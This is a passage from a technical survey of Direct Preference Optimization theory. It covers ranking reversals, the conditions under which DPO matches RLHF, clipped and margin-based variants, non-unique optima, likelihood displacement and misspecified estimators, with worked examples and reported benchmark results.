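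Suppose the reference log-odds are −30 nats and the reward gap is 2, which under the Bradley-Terry model means 88% of annotators prefer y_w. At β = 0.1 the reward adds 20 nats, so the optimal log-odds are −10 and the rejected response is still about 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one. At β = 0.05 the reward adds 40 nats, so the optimal log-odds are +10. The preferred response becomes the more probable one when β falls below 2/30, or about 0.067.

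The reversal is easiest to understand if y_w and y_l are the only possible responses. The reference then almost always gives y_l. Always giving y_w instead would increase the reward by 2 units and the KL divergence by 30 nats. The penalty for that divergence is 3 units at β = 0.1, which is more than the reward gained, but only 1.5 units at β = 0.05.

A difference in length alone can produce a gap of 30 nats between two responses' log-probabilities under the reference policy. This happens when the average token has a log-probability of −1 and one response is 30 tokens longer, regardless of which response is better.

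### Ranking accuracy in trained models

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. The accuracy of the implicit reward instead depends only on whether the log-ratio margin h = d − d_ref is positive.

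Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, two open models trained with DPO, each ranked 42% of the pairs in one validation set correctly. Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat, both trained with RLHF, ranked 40% correctly. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the response raised all four to 53% or 54%, so length explains part of the problem, but the models were still barely better than chance. Reference models also ranked most datasets poorly. Fine-tuning them on the preferred responses, which provides no information about which responses are worse, hardly helped.

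Chen and colleagues then calculated the accuracy that perfect optimisation would give, using the formula for the optimal odds and the proportion of raters who chose each response. For both DPO models it was at least 90% at every β they tried, with a median of 99%. On this estimate, few reversals would remain at the optimum, and most of the errors arise because training ends far from it. But the estimate may be too high. When all the raters agreed, the formula gave infinite odds, so Chen and colleagues substituted a proportion slightly below one, although agreement among a handful of raters is weak evidence that nearly everyone would agree.

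They also tracked how rankings changed during DPO training, using GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the Pythia run, they followed 1,000 training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs already in the right order.

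The two responses become equally probable when h = −d_ref, so the policy ranks a pair correctly only when the pair's loss is below −log σ(−βd_ref). This restates the earlier condition on d_ref in terms of the loss. Every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or 0.69. In the example with reference log-odds of −30, the loss must fall below 0.049 at β = 0.1, but only below 0.20 at β = 0.05. If the policy fits the 88% preference exactly, the loss on a comparison that y_w won is 0.13, which is low enough to correct the ranking at β = 0.05 but not at β = 0.1.

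Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They had a GPT-4 judge compare a Pythia model's responses to 500 training prompts with a baseline's. The win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early in training, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. In a second experiment, they multiplied the reference term in the loss by factors from 0 to 2, and the two measures moved together more closely when the reference had more influence. They suspect that pushing margins too far damages abilities acquired in pretraining. A model's ranking of two specific texts is also weak evidence of what it will write, because it will never produce either if both have a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰.

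### The effect of β on rankings

Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy after training two 7-billion-parameter models at different values of β. They chose each checkpoint by its validation loss and tested it on held-out pairs from the same GPT-4-scored dataset:

| β | Policy, Mistral-7B | Policy, Tulu-2-7B | Implicit reward, Mistral-7B | Implicit reward, Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
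| Before DPO | 0.435 | 0.439 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.462 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| 0.05 | 0.513 | 0.483 | 0.744 | 0.778 |
| 0.02 | 0.544 | 0.536 | 0.746 | 0.766 |
| 0.01 | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| 0.005 | 0.704 | 0.680 | 0.766 | 0.750 |

Between β = 0.1 and β = 0.005, the policy accuracy of Mistral-7B rose from 0.495 to 0.704, while its implicit-reward accuracy moved only from 0.718 to 0.766. For Tulu-2-7B, implicit-reward accuracy even fell slightly as policy accuracy rose by 22 points. (Liu and colleagues call the correlation between the strength of the KL constraint and policy accuracy "positive", but in their table accuracy rises as β falls.)

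This is roughly what the formula predicts. The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly when h > 0, and the policy does so when h > −d_ref. If halving β doubled h on every pair, the loss and the implicit-reward accuracy would stay the same, but the policy would overturn more of the reference's rankings. A lower β therefore seems to have done little to improve the models' ability to tell good responses from bad ones, and mostly to have let them change the probabilities more based on the same judgements. Better rankings did not ensure better text, since Tulu-2-7B produced degenerate text at β = 0.005.

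### Whether reversals break the equivalence with RLHF

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the same condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if d_ref > −Δr/β for every pair in the dataset. When a pair violates this condition, they say, the RLHF optimum favours the rejected response, while DPO keeps raising the preferred one.

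DPO's derivation doesn't need this condition. The Bradley-Terry step uses h, which equals Δr/β at the optimum and is positive whenever y_w has the higher reward. The sign of d* doesn't affect the algebra, as Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix.

The example with log-odds of −30 shows this. Suppose y_w wins 88% of the comparisons in the dataset and y_l wins the other 12%. The average loss is −0.88 log σ(βh) − 0.12 log σ(−βh), which is lowest where σ(βh) = 0.88. At β = 0.1 that means h = 20, so the log-odds are −30 + 20 = −10, as for RLHF, and DPO produces the same reversed ranking. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the data contain the true preference proportions and the policy can represent any distribution, both methods have the same optimal odds.

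Yang and colleagues' proof that the condition is necessary starts from the RLHF optimum, increases d slightly on one violating pair and shows that the DPO loss falls. But the loss falls only because the proof assumes y_w wins every comparison between the two responses. With such hard labels, the same change would lower the loss on any pair, including pairs that satisfy the condition. Their proof that the condition is sufficient assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry proportions. The results for violating and satisfying pairs therefore differ because the two proofs assume different labels, not because of the reference's log-odds.

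Hard labels matter because most preference datasets have only one label per pair. On a single labelled pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows and has no finite minimum, whereas the RLHF optimum under the true reward is finite. The two methods then disagree about every pair, not just those that violate the condition. But this comparison favours RLHF by giving it the true reward. A reward model fitted to the same labels uses the same logistic loss, so its reward gaps can also grow without limit. Chen and colleagues point out that infinite odds are correct if everyone prefers y_w, but that one person's label is a poor estimate of the proportion who do, so more labels are needed.

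Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradient is small when the reference log-odds are very negative, which leaves the policy stuck with the wrong ranking. This is false at the start of training, when the sigmoid factor σ(−βh) is 1/2 for every pair. The factor shrinks only as training succeeds and h grows. In the example at β = 0.1, it is 0.27 when h reaches 10 and 0.047 when h reaches 30, where the two responses are equally probable.

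A weaker version of the argument still holds. DPO's training signal fades before the ranking is correct, and a run that ends early can leave many pairs in the wrong order even though their loss has fallen, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. DPO's equivalence with RLHF doesn't prevent this, because the RLHF optimum can also have the wrong order.

It is harder to say how common violations are. Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition when Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the reference and β = 0.1. The reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, so a gap of 30 nats is not unusual. But Δr/β averaged only 0.20 nats, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. If these were Bradley-Terry rewards, annotators would choose the better response just 50.5% of the time. More likely, the scores Yang and colleagues used as rewards are on a much smaller scale, in which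 case 45.5% is close to the share of pairs on which the reference favours y_l. If the reward gap were 2 on every pair and the log-odds were normally distributed, the figure would be nearer 30%.

### Adding a margin to the loss

To prevent reversals, Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization. It adds γ times the average of d over the preference pairs to the regularised objective, which rewards the policy directly for ranking them correctly. Working through the DPO derivation with this extra term, and replacing the unknown optimal probabilities with the reference's, gives the loss

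$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta h-\gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

The subtracted margin γ keeps the gradient large for longer and raises the optimal log-odds by γ/β. A large enough γ guarantees that the optimum ranks every training pair correctly.

As written, the margin is far too large. A response with a reference probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ contributes γe²⁰⁰ to it, which would fix the sigmoid factor at 1, and training would keep increasing h indefinitely. The experiments used γ = 0.25, so the implementation presumably rescales the probabilities, perhaps by length.

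Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the responses with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 26.6% for the constrained method, 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO, a method without a reference policy. The differences were larger on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, where the constrained method scored 32.6%, DPO 28.9% and SimPO 30.0%. The 90% confidence interval for the constrained method lies just above DPO's but overlaps SimPO's.

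Another experiment made the reference worse on purpose. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from part of the dataset, then used the result as both the starting point and the reference for training on the rest. The last two columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with a newer judge:

| Share of data used to corrupt the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | Constrained Preference Optimization |
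|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The constrained method's advantage over DPO is large and consistent, but it can't be attributed to the reference alone, because more corruption also meant a worse initial model and less preference data. The constrained method also did worse with a corrupted reference; it had scored 34.0% with the uncorrupted one and the same judge.

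### Clipping the reference

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, make a simpler change. They call a pair pessimistic if the reference favours the rejected response, and describe DPO's fading gradient on such pairs as "premature satisfaction". Their method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces d_ref in the loss with max(0, d_ref):

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d-\max\{0,d_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big)$$

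When the reference favours y_w, this method is ordinary DPO. Otherwise, it treats the reference as neutral between the two responses. In the example at β = 0.1, the sigmoid factor starts at 0.95 instead of 0.5, and falls only to 0.5 by the time the two responses become equally probable.

Clipping also moves the minimum of the loss. With the 88% and 12% labels, the minimum is at log-odds of about +20, not −10. This is no longer the optimum of the KL-regularised objective with the original reference, so the ranking improves because clipping removes the reference's influence on that pair. This is sensible if the reference is wrong and the label is right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify the error if the label is wrong.

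In the cleanest test, Yuan and colleagues trained models with DPO and HyPO from the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint with identical settings. HyPO raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4% and won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO. For the main results, they also added a constant margin of 10 nats and used a reference already trained with SimPO, under which about 45% of pairs were still pessimistic. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3% to 34.7% for the model built from base Llama-3-8B, and from 40.9% to 49.5% for the instruction-tuned version.

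Clipping accounts for about half of the full method's improvement over DPO. The full method beat DPO by 8.9 points, averaged over raw and length-controlled win rates for both Llama models. Without the better reference policy and the constant margin, it scored 4.2 points lower, so clipping alone improved on DPO by 4.7 points.

Yang and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their baseline, which clips the reference log-odds at zero, reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for Constrained Preference Optimization under the same judge. They also propose, but have not tested, a stricter variant of their own method that requires d to exceed a minimum for every pair. Rearranging its loss gives exactly the smoothed version of HyPO, with the minimum as the clipping threshold, so the variant is almost the same as the baseline that did badly in their experiments.

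## Why finite preference data leaves the DPO loss with many optima

The regularised objective has exactly one best policy when every response has a reward, but the DPO loss on a finite set of preference pairs usually does not have a unique optimum. When all the labels on a pair agree, no finite log-ratio margin h minimises the loss. When annotators have compared only some of the responses to a prompt, the loss does not depend on how much probability goes to the rest. These two problems have different causes and need different remedies, though papers often discuss them together.

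### Unanimous labels

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem with unanimous labels to the Bradley-Terry model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) summarises the argument: if everyone prefers one response to another, the model can represent this only as an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then never produces the rejected response, whatever the value of β, because an infinite difference in reward outweighs any finite penalty.

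The margin h that minimises the loss also grows quickly as the labels approach unanimity. If a proportion p of annotators prefer y_w, this margin is log(p/(1−p))/β. At β = 0.1, it is 46 nats for 99% agreement, 69 for 99.9% and infinite for 100%.

A pair with a single label is always unanimous, even if the label was close to a coin toss. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The best margin for such a pair would be zero if it had many labels, divided evenly, but it is infinite when the pair has only one.

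### Missing comparisons

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the dataset contains one pair, which prefers y₁ to y₂. Here are two policies that DPO cannot tell apart:

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Margin h | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly y₁ | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 0.51 |
| Mostly y₃ | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 1.55 |

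Both trained policies make y₁ 99 times as probable as y₂, so at β = 0.1 both have a loss of 0.49. So does every policy of the form (0.99t, 0.01t, 1 − t), where t is the total probability of the two compared responses. More labels on this pair would change the best ratio of y₁ to y₂, but they would not determine t.

The KL penalty behind the derivation can't select one policy from the family without a reward for y₃. Each policy is the regularised optimum for some reward. At β = 0.1, the policy that mostly gives y₁ is optimal if annotators would choose y₃ over y₁ 48% of the time, and the one that mostly gives y₃ is optimal if they would do so 63% of the time. Both rates are plausible, and the data include no comparison of y₃ with y₁ that could rule either out.

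### Degenerate optima

Fisch and colleagues work out what happens when a dataset has both problems. They assume that there are no prompts, that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Their Proposition 1 states that at every global minimiser, the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}$$

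goes to infinity for every pair, for any β > 0. Corollary 1 adds the assumption that the reference gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A policy is then a global minimiser if and only if all its probability has moved off the rejected responses and each preferred response keeps some nonzero probability.

The preferred response only needs nonzero probability, so in the three-response example (0.01, 0, 0.99) minimises the loss just as (1, 0, 0) does. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while giving nearly all its probability to responses that never appear in the dataset and almost none to the ones annotators preferred.

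Fisch and colleagues say that β affects how fast training reaches such a solution but "cannot alter the final destination". For every positive β, the loss −log σ(βh) approaches zero as the margin h grows, but a smaller β requires a larger margin to reach the same loss. A loss of 0.01 requires a margin of 9.2 nats at β = 0.5 and 46 nats at β = 0.1. The gradient also shrinks as the margin grows. If gradient descent could adjust h directly, the margin after a long training time t would be roughly log(β²t)/β, which grows without limit but very slowly. The remark is therefore right about training that never ends, but in a finite run β can greatly affect where the policy finishes.

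The corollary describes which policies minimise the loss, but gradient descent may never get close to the worst of them. Suppose the policy in the three-response example has one logit (an unnormalised log-probability) per response. The loss depends only on the difference between the logits of y₁ and y₂, so training raises the logit of y₁, lowers that of y₂ by the same amount and leaves that of y₃ unchanged. The probability of y₁ rises at every step, and when the ratio of y₁ to y₂ reaches 99, the policy is about (0.943, 0.010, 0.047). Moving probability from y₁ to y₃ would require something else, such as parameters shared between responses. Language models have such parameters, so the example doesn't rule out this shift in them.

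### PPO solutions and DPO solutions

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the solutions of PPO are a proper subset of the solutions of DPO. A PPO solution here means a policy obtained by fitting a reward model to the preference pairs and then optimising the regularised objective exactly.

Every PPO solution is also a DPO solution. The proof starts with any reward model that fits the preference pairs as well as possible. The implicit reward of its optimal policy equals that reward model up to a constant for each prompt, so the policy's DPO loss is the same as the reward model's loss, and no policy can do better. DPO is therefore not safe from errors that PPO would exploit. If PPO reaches a bad policy because the reward model overrates some response, that policy minimises the DPO loss too.

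An example proves the other half of the theorem, that the DPO loss can have minimisers PPO cannot produce. The reference policy assigns probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) to responses y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the data contain one comparison, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the DPO loss. PPO cannot produce it, because the regularised optimum gives y₃ zero probability whenever the reference does.

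This example depends on the reference giving y₃ zero probability. If the reference gave y₃ even a tiny probability, a reward model could fit the pair equally well while rating y₃ very highly, and the optimal policy for that reward model would put most of the probability on y₃. Whenever the reference gives every response some probability, PPO and DPO have the same set of solutions, so any advantage of PPO has to come from which solution it reaches. Unlike DPO, PPO uses a reward model that gives y₃ a definite reward, however inaccurate, and applies the KL penalty to y₃ whenever the policy samples it.

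Xu and colleagues also ran a small test with eight prompts, eight responses and comparisons covering only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncompared responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low, which Xu and colleagues credit to the KL penalty. The test is a useful illustration, but it is so small that the outcome may depend heavily on how the networks happened to generalise.

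### A finite target margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=(h-c)^2$$

The target margin c is fixed and inversely proportional to the strength of regularisation. With a single label, the loss is now lowest when the margin h equals c, and it rises if h exceeds c. When labels disagree, the best margin is (2p − 1)c, where p is the proportion that favour y_w. This is half of c when 75% of the labels favour y_w, and c when all of them do.

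This solves the problem of infinite margins, but missing comparisons remain a problem because the loss still depends only on h. With c = 4.6, the policy that mostly gives y₁ and the one that mostly gives y₃ both have an IPO loss of zero.

Fisch and colleagues point out that using the same target for every pair can also make extra evidence for a response reduce its lead. Suppose the reference model gives three responses equal probability, and annotators prefer y₂ to y₁ and y₃ to y₂. IPO separates each of these pairs by c, which puts y₃ ahead of y₁ by 2c. If annotators then compare y₃ with y₁ directly and prefer y₃, the three targets conflict, and the least-squares compromise puts y₃ only 4c/3 ahead.

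### When the optimum is unique again

If the policy can represent any distribution, the DPO loss has a unique optimum when annotators disagree at least once about every pair they compare and their comparisons link all the responses to each prompt, directly or through other responses. The disagreement keeps each fitted reward gap finite.

On each compared pair, the average DPO loss is then a strictly convex function of h with a finite minimum. Chaining these margins across comparisons gives the ratio between any two responses' probabilities, and since the probabilities sum to one, the ratios determine the whole policy. In the three-response example, suppose annotators choose y₁ over y₂ in 61% of comparisons and y₃ over y₁ in 48%. At β = 0.1, the loss then has a single minimiser, the policy that mostly gives y₁. This policy is also the regularised optimum for the fitted reward, but it may not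 be the optimum for the true reward if the labels are few or don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Fisch and colleagues prove a related result for a loss that trains the implicit reward to match the differences in a known reward between pairs of responses. If the known reward is finite, the reference policy can produce every response, and the data include every possible pair, then the only policy that minimises the loss is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. A chain of pairs linking all the responses to each prompt would also be enough to make the minimiser unique.

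In practice, a dataset can't even include a chain of comparisons linking every possible response. It compares only a few responses to each prompt, so the probabilities of all the others depend on how the network generalises.

### How shared tokens displace the preferred response

The probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training even as the margin grows. This is called likelihood displacement. It can happen in a neural network because changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others.

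Fisch and colleagues study it in a bag-of-words model, which gives each token in the vocabulary one logit and ignores word order and context. Take a vocabulary of four words, with "it is true" preferred to "it is false". The words "it" and "is" appear in both responses, so their effects on the gradient cancel. Training raises the logit of "true" by some amount τ, lowers that of "false" by τ and leaves the other two unchanged. Starting from equal logits, this gives:

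| τ | Margin h | "it is true" | "it is false" | "true true true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.56% | 1.56% | 1.56% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.07% | 0.28% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.86% | 0.016% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.19% | 0.0005% | 74.7% |

The preferred response becomes slightly more probable and then much less probable. This model can make "true" more probable than "false" only by doing so at every position, which takes probability away from the two words the responses share. Fisch and colleagues prove that when the responses have equal length, probability moves towards a text that only repeats the token with the largest difference in count. They also prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls throughout training. This bound falls faster when the two responses are more alike. The probability itself can still rise for a while, as the table shows.

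A real language model can raise the probability of "true" after "it is" without raising it elsewhere, so this example exaggerates the problem. But some interference between similar responses remains even in models that use context.

### Displacement in language models

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, removed most of the usual suspects by training on one prompt at a time, with answers of one token. The prompts were statements to agree or disagree with. After a round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times for each model and pair of answers. For four of these combinations, the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs, was:

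| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

In the last row, the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer, which Razin and colleagues call benign. In the other three rows, some of it moved to answers with a different or opposite meaning, which they call catastrophic. Displacement occurs even with one training example and one-token responses, so it doesn't require limited model capacity, interference between examples or multiple tokens per response, the causes proposed in earlier work. Razin and colleagues report similar results for IPO, which is consistent with the fact that a finite target margin doesn't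 determine the preferred answer's own probability.

Their explanation uses the geometry of the model's final layer. The network turns the prompt into a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token z has a vector of its own, W_z. The logit of z is the inner product of the two. Training on a one-token pair pushes the hidden embedding in the direction W_w − W_l, so the log-probability of any other token z changes, up to a term shared by all tokens, in proportion to

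$$\langle W_z,\;W_w-W_l\rangle$$

An invented example with one dimension shows why Yes can gain when No is preferred to Never. Place Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never, as a stronger negative, at −1.5. The direction from Never to No is +0.5, which points towards Yes. A step in that direction lowers the logit of Never by 0.75 units and that of No by 0.5, and raises that of Yes by 0.5. The margin of No over Never has grown as intended, but Yes has gained the most. Unless Yes was much rarer than Never to begin with, No also becomes less probable. (This ignores changes to the token vectors themselves, which the full analysis includes.)

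Longer responses have a hidden embedding for each token. Let s_w and s_l be the sums of these embeddings over the preferred and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\lVert s_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, which should lead to more displacement. The derivation assumes that training can change each hidden embedding freely and replaces a set of coefficients with ones, so the score needed an empirical check. Razin and colleagues split UltraFeedback into subsets of 512 pairs around five percentiles of the score and trained on each subset separately. The ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement exactly. Preferred responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained probability in the lowest-scoring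 one. Edit distance, an earlier candidate, did not predict displacement.

The score's success may be partly due to length. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer, because nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive and a longer response adds more of them to the score's first term. Razin and colleagues normalised the score by length before using it to filter data.

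They tested that filter in a safety experiment. For each of a set of unsafe prompts, they sampled two responses from an already fairly safe model, labelled refusals as preferred and trained with DPO. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. In over 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals, and a general reward model had chosen the preferred one. As with No and Never, training the model to prefer one refusal to a very similar one moved probability to compliance. Choosing between the two refusals at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices did not cause the drop.

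Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. However, the filter had to discard at least 85% of the data, because refusal rates fell again when more than 15% was kept. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has improved many models. The danger seems greatest when the alternative to a good response is a harmful one and the data mostly compare good responses with each other.

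The two responses also overlap heavily in mathematical reasoning, since a wrong solution can share most of its steps with a right one. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the updates from preferred and rejected responses on three datasets. The updates opposed each other much more strongly on maths problems than on film reviews or dialogue, and the gradients from wrong solutions were consistently larger than those from correct ones. The paper also reports that correct solutions lost probability along with incorrect ones, but under a policy-gradient method rather than DPO.

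In the same study, DPO itself raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven maths benchmarks from 38.8% to 47.9%, but made almost no difference on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A model can evidently learn to solve more problems even in a setting prone to this interference, and the probability of particular training solutions is only a rough guide to whether it has done so.

### When the model cannot fit every preference

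With a free probability for every response, accurate Bradley-Terry proportions and enough comparisons to link them all, it makes no difference how often annotators compared each pair. One policy fits all of the proportions at once. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so there may be no such policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that the solution then depends on the counts. (A misspecified estimator is one whose model cannot match the process that generated the data.)

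For one pair, the expected loss is the entropy of the labels, which training cannot change, plus the KL divergence between the true preference probability p* and the policy's implied probability p_θ. Minimising the total loss therefore means minimising

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{yy'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{yy'}\,\|\,p^{\theta}_{yy'}\big)$$

where n is the number of times annotators compared y with y′. This projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the model can represent, with more weight on the pairs that annotators compared more often.

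Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, and the reference is θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. The true reward gap between a and c is 1, and the policy's implicit gap is βθ, so this pair alone would give θ = 1/β. The gap between a and b is −1 and the implicit gap is 2βθ, which gives θ = −1/(2β). For b and c the best value is θ = −2/β. No single θ satisfies all three. At β = 5 the results are:

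| Almost all comparisons | θ | a | b | c | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| a with c | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| a with b | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| b with c | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 2.16 | 1.90 |
| Regularised optimum | −0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.04 | 2.02 |

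If annotators mostly compare a with c, DPO makes the best response, b, less probable and lowers the expected reward below that of the untrained policy. When the other two pairs have equal counts, this happens once annotators compare a with c only about 3.6 times as often as each of them, which makes θ positive. If they mostly compare b with c, DPO raises the expected reward but moves the policy further than the KL penalty justifies.

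These failures occur even when data is unlimited and accurately labelled, optimisation is perfect, and the reference gives each response a probability of one third. More labels in the same proportions would not help. RLHF with an accurate reward model would reach θ = −0.11 whatever the counts, because the regularised objective averages over the policy's responses rather than the annotators' pairs.

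Their correction, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response, so that the loss can fit preferences the policy cannot represent. Left unrestricted, the δ values could fit all the preferences and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore limits them to changes in reward that would not move the regularised optimum, at least to a first approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]=0$$

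Here the gradient is taken at the reference policy's parameters. In the example, it is 1 for a, −1 for b and 0 for c, so the condition requires δ to be equal for a and b. The adjustments then cancel in the comparison of a with b, so θ alone must fit that gap, which gives θ = −1/(2β), or −0.10. The δ values account for the remainder in the other two comparisons. The result no longer depends on the counts and is close to the exact optimum of −0.11. The two differ because the theory approximates the policy as linear near the reference, which becomes exact only as β grows.

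For a language model, AuxDPO has one δ for each response in the dataset and adds a penalty for violating the condition on average over those responses. This follows the theory only loosely, because a model usually has many more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients of different responses are probably linearly independent. If they are, only δ = 0 satisfies the sampled condition exactly, and AuxDPO approaches DPO as the penalty gets stronger. Any gain over DPO must then come from allowing small violations of the condition.

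AuxDPO still produced large gains. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested its generated answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These results don't establish that the gains came from addressing misspecification, since a separate δ for each response could also help by absorbing incorrect labels.

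## Whether the DPO loss keeps the policy near the reference

At the optimum of the regularised objective, the policy never gives a response that the reference would never give, but the DPO loss doesn't impose this limit during training. Every pair starts with a gradient weight of 1/2, however improbable its preferred response is under the reference, and no term in the loss measures how far the policy has moved overall. Some papers nevertheless credit DPO with keeping the trained policy close to the reference. *P²-DPO* (2026), which uses preference training to reduce hallucination in models that process images, states that DPO "ensures" this through a KL penalty, and concludes that DPO cannot learn a response the reference would never give because the gradient vanishes.

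### Log-ratios on the policy's own responses

Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so estimating it requires generating new ones as the policy changes. DPO generates none and uses only the difference between the log-ratios of two stored responses. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same factor leaves this loss unchanged. The loss therefore restrains the ratio between the two probabilities but doesn't limit how far either moves from its reference value.

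Averaging the stored log-ratios would not recover the KL. Take the earlier example in which the reference gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the only stored pair prefers y₁ to y₂. For the two policies with the same DPO loss, the log-ratios are:

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Average over the stored pair | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly y₁ | 0.68 | −3.91 | 0 | −1.61 | 0.51 |
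| Mostly y₃ | −3.70 | −8.29 | 1.60 | −6.00 | 1.55 |

Both averages are negative, which a KL divergence can't be, and the policy further from the reference has the lower average. That policy's probability has shifted to y₃, which is not in the pair.

Importance sampling can sometimes correct for this kind of mismatch. It weights each stored response by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the distribution that generated the data. But if the policy's typical responses are e⁵⁰ times as probable under the policy as under that distribution, a dataset of realistic size will contain practically none of them, and no weighting can make up for their absence.

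Forward KL is easier to use offline because it averages over the reference model's responses, which developers can generate once before training. Oh and colleagues add a forward-KL penalty to their offline method for this reason.

### Global and local coverage

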